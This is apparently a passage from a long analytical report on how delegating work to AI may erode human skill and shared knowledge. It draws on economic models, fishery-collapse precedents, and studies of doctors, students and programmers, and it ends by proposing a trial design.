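Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak of this kind, under a mild condition on what people know before they start. In some settings the peak is at zero, so any AI advice is harmful in the long run. These results depend on the assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, so the model is a poor guide to subjects where AI does contribute.

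### The condition for collapse

In the table, general knowledge declines smoothly as AI improves. The table uses an elasticity of effort of 1, meaning that effort falls by 1% when the reward for effort falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can collapse, because a community whose general knowledge falls too low will lose the rest.

The figure of 4 comes from comparing two quantities when general knowledge is already scarce. Suppose the stock halves:

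- The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter, because there is less to go out of date.
- The reward for effort falls by about 29%, because it is proportional to the square root of the stock.

With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of exactly 4, effort falls to a quarter, the amount needed.

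When the elasticity is above 4 and AI is not too accurate, the model has two stable states, one with plentiful general knowledge and one with none. Better AI raises the minimum stock of knowledge a community needs to avoid collapse. At a critical accuracy, the state with plentiful knowledge disappears, and general knowledge declines to zero from any starting point. The stock is still well above zero just before this happens, so a community that tracked only its stock could get little warning.

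No one has measured this elasticity for any profession. At the threshold value of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. That seems high for doctors, who must complete years of training whatever the AI can do, and more plausible for hobbyists who learn programming in their spare time. The threshold also depends on how effort turns into general knowledge. If the contribution to general knowledge is proportional to the square of effort, the threshold drops from 4 to 2.

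The evidence that people contribute less is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and on the parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can most easily replace. But if the missing questions are mostly ones somebody had already answered, general knowledge has lost very little.

### AI that adds to general knowledge

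AI produces some general knowledge itself. In mathematics, software can check an AI's proof, so the proof adds to what everyone knows even if no person made an effort. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to include a constant flow of knowledge from AI. General knowledge then never reaches zero, though better advice still lowers it. In practice, the advances that improve the advice may also increase the flow. A large enough flow would make up for the lost human effort. This is most likely where results are easy to check, and least likely in subjects such as medicine, where testing a new treatment requires patients and takes years.

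AI can also help people find and share what others have learned, which has the opposite effect to personal advice. In the model, better sharing always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the size of the community that shares its knowledge. For a very large community with an elasticity of 5, sharing with ten times as many people would raise the critical accuracy by about 0.9 on the table's scale.

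The proposed regulation is much harder to imagine in practice. A regulator would withhold AI advice until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit the advice's accuracy. The calculation counts only average welfare in the very long run, so it leaves out patients who get worse treatment during the recovery. Everyone would also want an exemption, because each person is better off with more accurate advice as long as others keep learning. Paying programmers to write up their solutions would address the externality more directly.

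### Who bears the loss

In *The Augmentation Trap*, the loss falls mainly on the worker, whose skill has to last for the rest of her career. It can also fall on the firm's long-term shareholders if the manager leaves before output drops. The worker might offset some of her loss by demanding higher pay for a job that will make her less employable, but the model does not include a labour market. It also omits the effects of many firms eroding the same skill at once, although Caosun and Aral warn that this might leave too few experts to train the next generation.

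A loss of general knowledge harms everyone who relies on the common stock, including people who never use AI. People in this model live for only one period, so they have no future of their own to plan for. Longer lives would change little, because even a programmer who worked for 40 years would have almost no effect on the stock by herself. The firms in Lovett's model face the same problem when they cut entry-level jobs.

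So a company can remedy the first kind of loss by changing how it pays its managers, but the second kind would remain even if every manager were perfectly patient.

### When giving up a skill is efficient

Many people have lost skills without regretting it. Someone who no longer does long division by hand has more time for other mathematics, and an economist might say the same of a programmer who has forgotten the details of a language that AI now writes for her. On this view, if a model counts lost skill as harm, its conclusion that losing skill is harmful is already one of its assumptions.

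*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) uses historical examples to support a related objection, that handing over mental work need not reduce skill. It cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. It also notes that few people believe writing has weakened human thought, though Plato feared it would. The calculator studies are evidence against assuming that every tool erodes skill, but they can't show whether losing a skill is worthwhile, because the students didn't lose any.

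*The Augmentation Trap* largely supports the efficiency argument. If α is 3 in the case described earlier, the best choice is to delegate everything, and the worker ends up with no skill and twice the output. The model may be too pessimistic, because using AI never builds skill in it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that a programmer who delegates routine coding might become better at designing systems or evaluating AI output.

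They can still reply that efficiency depends on who decides. A worker who gives up a skill after weighing the consequences has made a reasonable trade. If her manager makes that decision for her, the manager may gain while she loses, and her loss won't show up in the firm's output figures for years. Her skill may also be needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong, and the production function leaves out that value.

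The argument made by Acemoglu and colleagues can still apply when a worker decides for herself, because her choice may be efficient for her and still harm other people. This is true only if practising the skill produces knowledge that others use. A clerk who stops doing long division doesn't deprive others of knowledge, but a doctor who stops investigating unusual cases may leave a disease undescribed. Her patients could be well served for years before anyone noticed the loss.

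## Fisheries and lakes as precedents for sudden collapse

In the 1970s, ecologists were studying tipping points in populations that people harvest or predators eat. They have since looked for tipping points in real seas and lakes, and have good evidence for some, but can rarely tell in advance where one lies. Even the best-known fishery collapse may have been caused more by how people fished than by a threshold in the biology of the fish.

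### A fishery with a fixed quota

Suppose that a bay can support 1,000 tonnes of fish and that, without fishing, a stock of N tonnes grows each year by

0.4 × N × (1 − N/1000)

Fish stocks grow slowly when they are small, because few fish are breeding, and when they are large, because food runs short. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes.

If a fleet takes 90 tonnes every year, the stock stays constant at about 658 or 342 tonnes, where growth is also 90 tonnes a year. The upper level is stable, but the lower one is a tipping level. After a bad winter, a stock of 350 tonnes would recover, but a stock of 330 would grow by only 88 tonnes a year and the fleet would eventually catch every fish. Raising the quota brings the two levels closer together until they meet at 500 tonnes, when the quota is 100. With any larger quota, the stock collapses whatever its initial size.

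The collapse can take decades. If the quota rises from 90 to 110, the stock falls from 658 to 524 after ten years, 418 after 20 and 180 after 30, and reaches zero less than three years later. Returning to the old quota of 90 lets the stock recover after 20 years but not after 25, because by then it has just dropped below 342. After 30 years, the stock would recover only if the quota were cut below 59.

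A fixed quota is dangerous because it takes a larger share of the stock as the stock shrinks. A quota of 90 tonnes takes 14% of a 658-tonne stock but 26% of a 342-tonne stock. In the delegation loop, people similarly hand over a larger share of their work as their skill falls.

*Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states* (May, 1977) examines models in which a population can settle at more than one level. In one type, predators eat more as prey become more common, but only up to a limit. If the fleet behaves this way and catches 90 × N²/(N² + 50²) tonnes from a stock of N tonnes, a collapsed stock survives at about 12 tonnes instead of disappearing. A healthy stock collapses when the maximum catch rises from 90 tonnes to above about 101, and a collapsed stock recovers only when the maximum falls below about 38. The models of AI adoption show the same kind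 of hysteresis.

### The collapse of northern cod

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign trawlers took much of the catch until 1977, when Canada extended its control to 200 miles from shore.

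The stock then partly recovered. *Learning from History* (1996), by Canada's Fisheries Resource Conservation Council, describes how rising catch rates made people optimistic. Critics called the official stock estimates too low, and the industry invested in powerful new boats with electronics for finding fish. Managers had aimed for the fleet to catch about 20% of the commercial stock each year, but by the time the government closed Canada's Atlantic groundfisheries, fishing was killing fish about four times as fast as natural causes, which works out at roughly half the stock a year.

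Commercial catch rates were a poor measure of the decline because the remaining cod still gathered in dense groups. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compares research survey tows between 1981 and 1992. The share that caught less than 100 kg rose from 76% to 97%, and the share that caught 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But the share that caught more than 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Trawler crews that found the dense groups could therefore keep filling their nets even as cod became scarce elsewhere.

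Inshore fishers, who set traps and nets and waited for cod to arrive, noticed much more. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, they reported that catch rates had fallen by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets over the 12 years before the fishery closed, even though they were fishing harder.

It is less clear how much the catch-rate data misled the scientists. *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) warns that using commercial catch rates to track a stock creates a major risk of overestimating it. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (Shelton, 2005) re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone. It found that commercial data had inflated the estimates in some years, but no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Better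 estimates might not have prevented the collapse. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, the federal government ignored scientists' recommendation to halve the quota.

By 1992 the cod spawning stock was about 1% of its estimated peak. On 2 July the government announced a two-year ban on cod fishing, which affected about 40,000 fishers and related workers. The ban lasted until 2024, though small inshore fisheries operated in most years.

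### Why recovery took so long

*Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) found that even at low numbers, each spawner could produce many potential replacements. This is evidence against the cod having fallen below a biological tipping level, where the survivors would have struggled to replace themselves. The paper also found that fishing killed a growing share of the cod as their numbers fell, as happens under the fixed quota in the worked example.

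But overfishing alone doesn't easily explain the slow recovery. In the worked example, a stock at 1% of capacity recovers to half of capacity within 12 years if fishing stops. Fisheries and Oceans Canada points to poor feeding conditions. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its earlier numbers. In the department's model, natural causes also account for many of the cod deaths around 1992 to 1994. However, *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* concludes that excessive fishing was the only significant cause of the collapse. Decades of catch records and surveys have not settled how much each cause contributed.

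Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock of northern cod grew from 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 in 2026, and gives a 70% probability that it is in the "Healthy Zone". The department acknowledges that part of the improvement in status comes from lower thresholds, which it revised as its estimates of the stock's productivity changed. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* denies that cod have increased meaningfully. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate that nearly doubled in four years, though the estimate is uncertain, partly because the assessors left out recent tagging data that conflicted with the surveys and catches.

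### How far skill resembles a fish stock

Good results at the accounting firm hid the accountants' loss of skill, much as the trawlers' catches hid the decline of the cod. The research surveys showed that decline because they also sampled places where fish were scarce. An employer can similarly detect skill loss by withholding AI on randomly chosen tasks. The employer should also keep the pass mark fixed, so it doesn't drift down as the bank's service standard did.

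The comparison is much weaker for recovery. A cod stock can regrow only from the cod that are left, but a person who has lost a skill can relearn it from somebody else or, as the accountants did, from old records. The model named after an ecological paradox makes learning nearly proportional to existing skill, so it makes a person's recovery depend too much on the skill they have left.

A whole profession is a better match for a fish stock. Its experts train its beginners, so losing experts reduces its ability to produce new ones, just as losing spawning adults reduces a cod stock's ability to replace itself. But a profession with few experts left may still have textbooks, and perhaps AI, to teach beginners.

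### Warning signs before a collapse

In the fishery example, the stock recovers from small disturbances more slowly as the quota approaches 100. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. Slower recovery also makes the stock vary more, because the effects of one bad year have not faded before the next arrives. The table assumes random shocks of the same average size at every quota.

| Yearly catch | Stable stock | Time to recover halfway from a small shock | Variance compared with no fishing |
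|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.7 years | 1 |
| 50 | 854 | 2.5 years | 1.4 |
| 90 | 658 | 5.5 years | 3.2 |
| 99 | 550 | 17 years | 10 |

A manager could in principle notice the growing variance without knowing the growth rate or the tipping level.

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested this idea on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass, a species that eats other fish. The researchers added 42 more bass in three batches during 2008 and 2009, and the bass produced over a thousand young. The small fish hid in the shallows and declined in number, while larger water fleas, which graze on algae, became more common. By August 2010 the lake resembled an unaltered comparison lake nearby, where bass already dominated.

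Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes. In 2009 chlorophyll levels began to vary much more than in the other lake and to recover very slowly from small disturbances. These signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The experiment is good evidence that the signals can occur outside computer simulations. But the signals appeared while the food web was already changing, and the researchers did not test whether acting on them could have reversed the change. Carpenter and colleagues also describe the conditions as ideal, because they changed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a second lake exposed to the same weather. They warn that the signals may fail when something pushes a system across a threshold too fast. AI use at work could easily be such a case, since a new model can become available to a whole company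 overnight.

### Selected cases and false alarms

Researchers often test warning signals on historical collapses, which can make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 still collapsed by chance. Rising variance, one such signal, was more common in these 266 than in the simulations as a whole, because a population collapses by chance only after a run of bad luck, which itself looks like a warning.

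They compare this to a mistake in a 1968 California court case. The prosecution showed that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match a witness's description and wrongly inferred that a defendant who matched it was very unlikely to be innocent.

Case studies of lost skill have a similar weakness. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied the accounting firm's skill loss because it had already happened. If they found that staff had stopped reading the program's explanations before losing skill, they would still need to know how often that happens at firms where staff keep their skills. Experiments that follow every group from the start avoid this problem.

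Even without such selection, warning signals can be unreliable. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings fitted each of three datasets with two models, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well two methods could tell the two groups of records apart. One method tests for rising variance, and the other compares how well the two models fit.

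| Data behind the simulations | Collapses caught by rising variance | Collapses caught by comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 measurements | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory, 16 measurements | 5% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core, 121 measurements | 5.4% | 100% |

Both methods allow false alarms in 5% of stable systems. Random alarms at the same rate would catch 5% of collapses, and rising variance did no better than that for the water fleas and little better for the ice core. Setting the alarm to catch 90% of collapses would produce false alarms in 49% to 93% of stable systems.

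An employer who tested staff every three months would need ten years to collect 40 measurements. The results in the table are also a best case, because every simulated collapse was the kind that the methods are designed to detect. For most employers, a falling average score would be a more useful warning than a rising variance.

### How common are thresholds?

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) searched for thresholds in 4,601 measured effects from field experiments and observations. The effects came from 36 sets of studies on pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 sets, the response changed as the pressure increased. Crossing a threshold should also make the responses more spread out, but only three sets had a pattern consistent with this. No set had responses that fell into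 two separate groups, the pattern expected if ecosystems were switching between two states.

They also found that some ecosystems changed more than fivefold under even the weakest pressures. People who expect a safe zone below a threshold may therefore underestimate the effects of small pressures. An employer who assumes that light AI use can't affect anyone's skill could make the same mistake.

The result doesn't show that thresholds are rare. When Hillebrand and colleagues tried their tests on artificial data, moderate random variation hid thresholds they had built in. Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, reply that pooling ecosystems with different thresholds also hides them, and that there is extensive evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems. They add that knowing a threshold exists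 can help even if nobody knows where it is. In one behavioural experiment, this knowledge led people who shared a resource to avoid the threshold.

Their point about pooling also applies to studies of AI. Suppose 100 programmers each lose a skill abruptly, but at different, evenly spaced levels of AI capability. Their average skill then falls in a straight line as AI capability rises. A trial that gave teams AI models of different strengths could find a smooth decline in the average even if every person had a tipping point, so the researchers would also have to look at individual scores.

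Both sides agree that thresholds are hard to locate in advance. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) argue that field observations can only suggest alternative stable states, and that diagnosing them well requires experiments and models. Where ecologists have done this work, as in some lakes, thresholds deserve to be taken seriously. A threshold in an equation is not enough evidence by itself, because a small change in the equation's assumptions can remove it.

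A small change to the fishing rule can remove the tipping level, even if the fish grow exactly as before. If the fleet takes 20% of the stock each year instead of a fixed tonnage, the stock settles at 500 and the catch is 100 tonnes, the most that the bay can sustain. At 25%, the stock settles at 375 and the catch drops to about 94. If the fleet then goes back to 20%, the stock recovers to 500. For AI, the corresponding question is how much more work people hand over as their skill falls, and answering it requires data on real people.

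## What has been measured about skill, delegation and checking

Several studies have found that people do worse without AI after using it. It is much less clear how long this lasts, whether people who lose skill go on to delegate more, and how well people check AI output. Most studies measure only one or two of these things, often in a single session, so the evidence covers only parts of the delegation loop.

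### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The 19 doctors studied, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

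The decline may have had causes other than the software. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways.

Some of the study's less prominent results also raise doubts. With the software running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. In a previous trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

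The decline was also much larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. One would expect this pattern if the women had happened to have an unusually good three months before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the clinics that started with the highest detection rates.

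*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only this one study with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a second. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

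| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unassisted detection changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss was real but temporary. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Nobody tested the Norwegians without AI during the AI period, so they may have lost skill and regained it, or never lost any. The Norwegian measure also ignores polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. In Poland, doctors found about the same average number of advanced adenomas, a more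 dangerous kind of polyp, before and after AI was introduced.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

### Learning something new with AI

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave nearly 1,000 high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. A version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, improved practice results by 127%. According to KQED, students who used the tutor scored about the same on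 the test as those who had practised without AI.

A teacher who looked only at the practice work would therefore have concluded that both chatbots helped a lot, when neither raised test scores.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

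The largest gap was in debugging questions, which test the ability to find and explain errors in code. A typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it, so the group without AI had more practice at fixing errors. The experiment is therefore some of the most direct evidence that delegation can weaken the skills needed for oversight.

Quiz scores seem to have depended a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while those who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. These groups had only seven and four members, though, and people who ask conceptual questions may be better learners anyway. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior.

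In both experiments, people failed to gain a skill, so a modeller can't use the results to set a rate of forgetting.

### Ten minutes of fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found an effect after even less exposure. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Some participants worked with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems, while the others never had access to it.

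| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first version is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying answers. The rule therefore excluded weak participants mainly from the group without AI. In the second version, everyone took a short test before the AI became available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

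The AI group had missed some practice and may also have lost patience, but ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Participants received the same pay whether or not they answered correctly, so they lost no money by giving up. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes their own work feel slower and AI more tempting. If so, AI use can reinforce itself even when people lose no skill.

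A four-week study of how well people recognise misinformation supports the idea of a short-lived effect. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants judged items before, during and after AI help in each session. Their accuracy just after the help fell from week to week, but their accuracy at the start of each session did not show a comparable decline, so they had apparently recovered between sessions. A modeller should probably represent this temporary drop as a separate quantity that rises and falls within hours, because treating it as lost skill would imply an implausibly high rate of forgetting.

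### How fast unused skills fade

Research on disuse is older and much larger. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Krakauer's much shorter half-life of 48 days for cognitive skills comes from a curve that levels off. It is the time people take to lose half of what they will eventually lose, which may be much less than half of the skill. Using 48 days as the half-life of the skill itself will overestimate forgetting unless people eventually lose all of it.

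Researchers have not settled whether forgetting levels off. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found larger losses after long breaks than after breaks of less than a day, but no clear linear relationship between the length of the break and the loss. People may forget quickly and then stop, or the studies of long breaks may have involved different tasks from the studies of short ones.

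Pilots are the closest precedent for experts who supervise a machine. *The enrichment paradox* cites simulator studies by Casner and Schooler in which airline pilots kept their manual flying skills fairly well but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. Bainbridge had worried that both kinds of skill would decline. If programmers follow the pilots' pattern, they may still be able to type out a function long after they have lost track of how the whole system fits together.

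### People who kept their skills

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system. During outages, when agents had to answer customers alone, those who had used the system for a while still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. The AI had learned from the company's best agents, so reading its suggestions was somewhat like watching an expert work. This is good evidence for Huang and Vishnoi's extension in which people learn from AI output. It doesn't show that agents would keep improving if the AI sent the replies itself.

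*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that the effect differs between people. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had made it onto teams for two elite competitions. The elite programmers may have used AI to supplement their practice instead of replacing it, or they might have improved however they used it.

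### How much people delegate

A study of 875 store managers who could delegate decisions to an AI system provides the best evidence that small differences in delegation can grow. Managers who recognised the AI's abilities became more willing to delegate over time, while others reduced its role. Their experience with the AI shaped their willingness to delegate, which then affected how they judged the AI.

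This resembles the two end states in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but it could happen without any loss of skill, because the managers were forming opinions about the AI. The statistical method also sorts people into a limited number of hidden states, which probably makes them look more divided than they are. The managers who delegated readily tended to perform better, so these results don't suggest that delegation was harming them.

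*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask AI for help. Participants asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. The first result supports the models in which cheap AI starts the loop of delegation and skill loss. The second is weaker evidence that AI help reduces skill, because people who struggle with puzzles are more likely to ask for help.

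Usage records from AI companies cover far more people. In its Economic Index, Anthropic reported that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% over roughly the first eight months of 2025. By that November, collaborative conversations were again the more common kind. Such records measure what people do with the AI, but not how much work they still do without it. A programmer may delegate twice as many tasks and still write as much code herself as before, in which case her practice hasn't fallen.

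In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, about one in six of the 37 participants who said they had not used the AI had sent it at least one message. Self-reports of AI use therefore cannot fully replace usage records.

### How often people check

There is even less data on checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

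The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that oversight got worse, because a supervisor who watches loosely and steps in when something looks wrong provides more oversight than one who approves every step without reading it. The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that oversight improved either, since experienced users may give the agent harder tasks and so see more mistakes. Usage logs don't record the total number of errors, so the share that people catch can't be calculated from them.

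Lenharo reports a survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey figures don't show whether this concern leads people to check more carefully or practise more. If it does, the models need another balancing loop.

### Relearning

The evidence on relearning is the weakest, although in Lambiotte's model relearning determines whether a population can stop relying on AI. The accountants in the Northern European firm took about two years to improve clearly, but their training was compulsory and no one measured their starting level. In the misinformation study, performance recovered within a week, but the earlier drop may not have been a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues tested people after AI use ended, but didn't know whether those people had lost any skill.

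The students who used the maths tutor were not the ones who did worse with the ordinary chatbot, so they had no loss to recover from. *The enrichment paradox* nevertheless describes them as having "recovered fully" and treats them as preliminary evidence about recovery.

Retesting people is also difficult because every test gives them some practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. If a doctor has used AI for a year, her first ten colonoscopies without it might best measure how much skill she has lost, and the next hundred might show how quickly she regains it.

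### Two curves that fit the same result

Suppose that the Polish decline was entirely due to lost skill. *The enrichment paradox* turns it into a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week by assuming that skill falls towards zero. If skill instead levels off at 70% of its starting value, the same decline implies a rate of 0.10 a week. With t in weeks, the two curves are

- falling to zero: skill = e^(−0.02t)
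- levelling off: skill = 0.7 + 0.3 × e^(−0.1t)

| Weeks with AI | Falling to zero | Levelling off at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 90% |
| 12 | 79% | 79% |
| 26 | 59% | 72% |
| 52 | 35% | 70% |
| 104 | 12% | 70% |

The curve that levels off has the faster rate of forgetting but predicts the smaller loss. After a year, doctors working without AI would find adenomas in about 20% of colonoscopies if their skill were levelling off, and in about 10% if it were falling toward zero. A hospital might reasonably accept 20% if the software hardly ever failed, but surely not 10%.

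The choice of 70% is arbitrary, since a curve that levels off anywhere below 79% can fit too. The rate is uncertain even if skill does fall to zero:

- The study's margin of error allows a relative decline of anywhere between 6% and 37%, which gives rates from 0.005 to 0.038 a week.
- The 22.4% is an average over about three months, not the level at the end. A steady exponential decline with that average would need a rate of about 0.04.
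- The formula assumes that the doctors delegated everything, but AI assisted only 53% of the colonoscopies in the later period.

More data from the same three months would narrow the margin of error but would not distinguish between the curves. Even if the starting detection rate were known exactly, it would take almost 900 unassisted colonoscopies to tell the curves apart reliably at six months. At one year, fewer than 100 would be enough, so a researcher with a limited budget would gain much more by waiting than by enlarging the sample.

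Researchers need both a long series of measurements and a comparison group that goes through the same changes without AI. Two decades of PISA scores were not enough to distinguish a modest decline from a near-total one, and in aircraft production, a change of design looked like forgetting.

### A study that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without. This removes differences between doctors, but if skill returns slowly, those who start with AI will carry their loss into the period without it. A better design would treat that recovery as something to measure. A large software company could do it as follows:

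1. Randomly assign whole teams to work without AI, with unrestricted AI, or with AI for all but a fifth of their tasks.
2. Test people without AI at the start and after 4, 12, 26 and 52 weeks. Give some people fewer tests than others, to find out how much the tests themselves help.
3. Withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams after 12, 26 or 52 weeks, and keep testing them for another six months.
4. Log which tasks people delegate, how long they spend reviewing the results and what they change. Plant known errors and record how many they catch.
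5. Offer refresher training to randomly chosen people who still have AI, and see whether they then delegate less.

The repeated tests would show whether skill levels off. Withdrawing AI at different times would help show how people relearn, because teams that had used it for a year should have lost more skill than those that had used it for 12 weeks. If learning requires existing skill, as *The enrichment paradox* assumes, the teams that lost the most should recover slowly at first. If people learn faster when they have more to learn, as in the simple worked example, those teams should regain more skill per month than the others.

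The refresher training is useful for testing whether low skill increases delegation, since assigning people to use AI tests only whether delegation lowers skill. The feedback loop requires both effects. If training raises people's skill and they go on delegating just as much, then skill has little effect on delegation, and the case for a tipping point between people who started out slightly different is weak.

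The number of people needed is large but manageable. If changes in test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take about 140 people per group, assuming each person's score changes independently. With teams of ten whose members are moderately alike, it would take about 270 per group, or roughly 800 for all three groups. Comparing the teams that lose AI at different times with the same precision would take more.

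Cheating would be a serious problem. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and 25% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings in the second. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If a quarter of the group without AI used it as much as the group allowed to use it, a true difference of eight points would look like six.

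Researchers should also pay test-takers for correct answers, so that a lack of effort doesn't look like a lack of skill. Some tests should take place right after a day of working with AI and others after a few days without it, because a skill gap that disappears within days needs a different remedy from one that lasts for months.

Few companies will want to keep a third of their programmers away from AI for a year. But many will introduce new tools for tasks that their staff still do by hand, usually giving them to a few teams first. Choosing those teams at random and testing everyone beforehand would provide much of the same evidence at little extra cost.

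## The Limits to Growth and the use of such models in AI strategy

A company can test AI on randomly chosen teams, but a government has no second society to compare with its own, so it has to rely on a model to estimate what decades of delegation will do to the whole society. The main precedent is World3, the system dynamics simulation of population, industry and natural resources behind *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). The book sold 10 million copies, and its critics found problems that delegation models share.

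### How World3 works

In 1970 Forrester attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, businesspeople and officials worried about global problems. On the flight home he sketched a model of the world, and he published a version of it in *World Dynamics* (1971). His former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built a more detailed version, World3.

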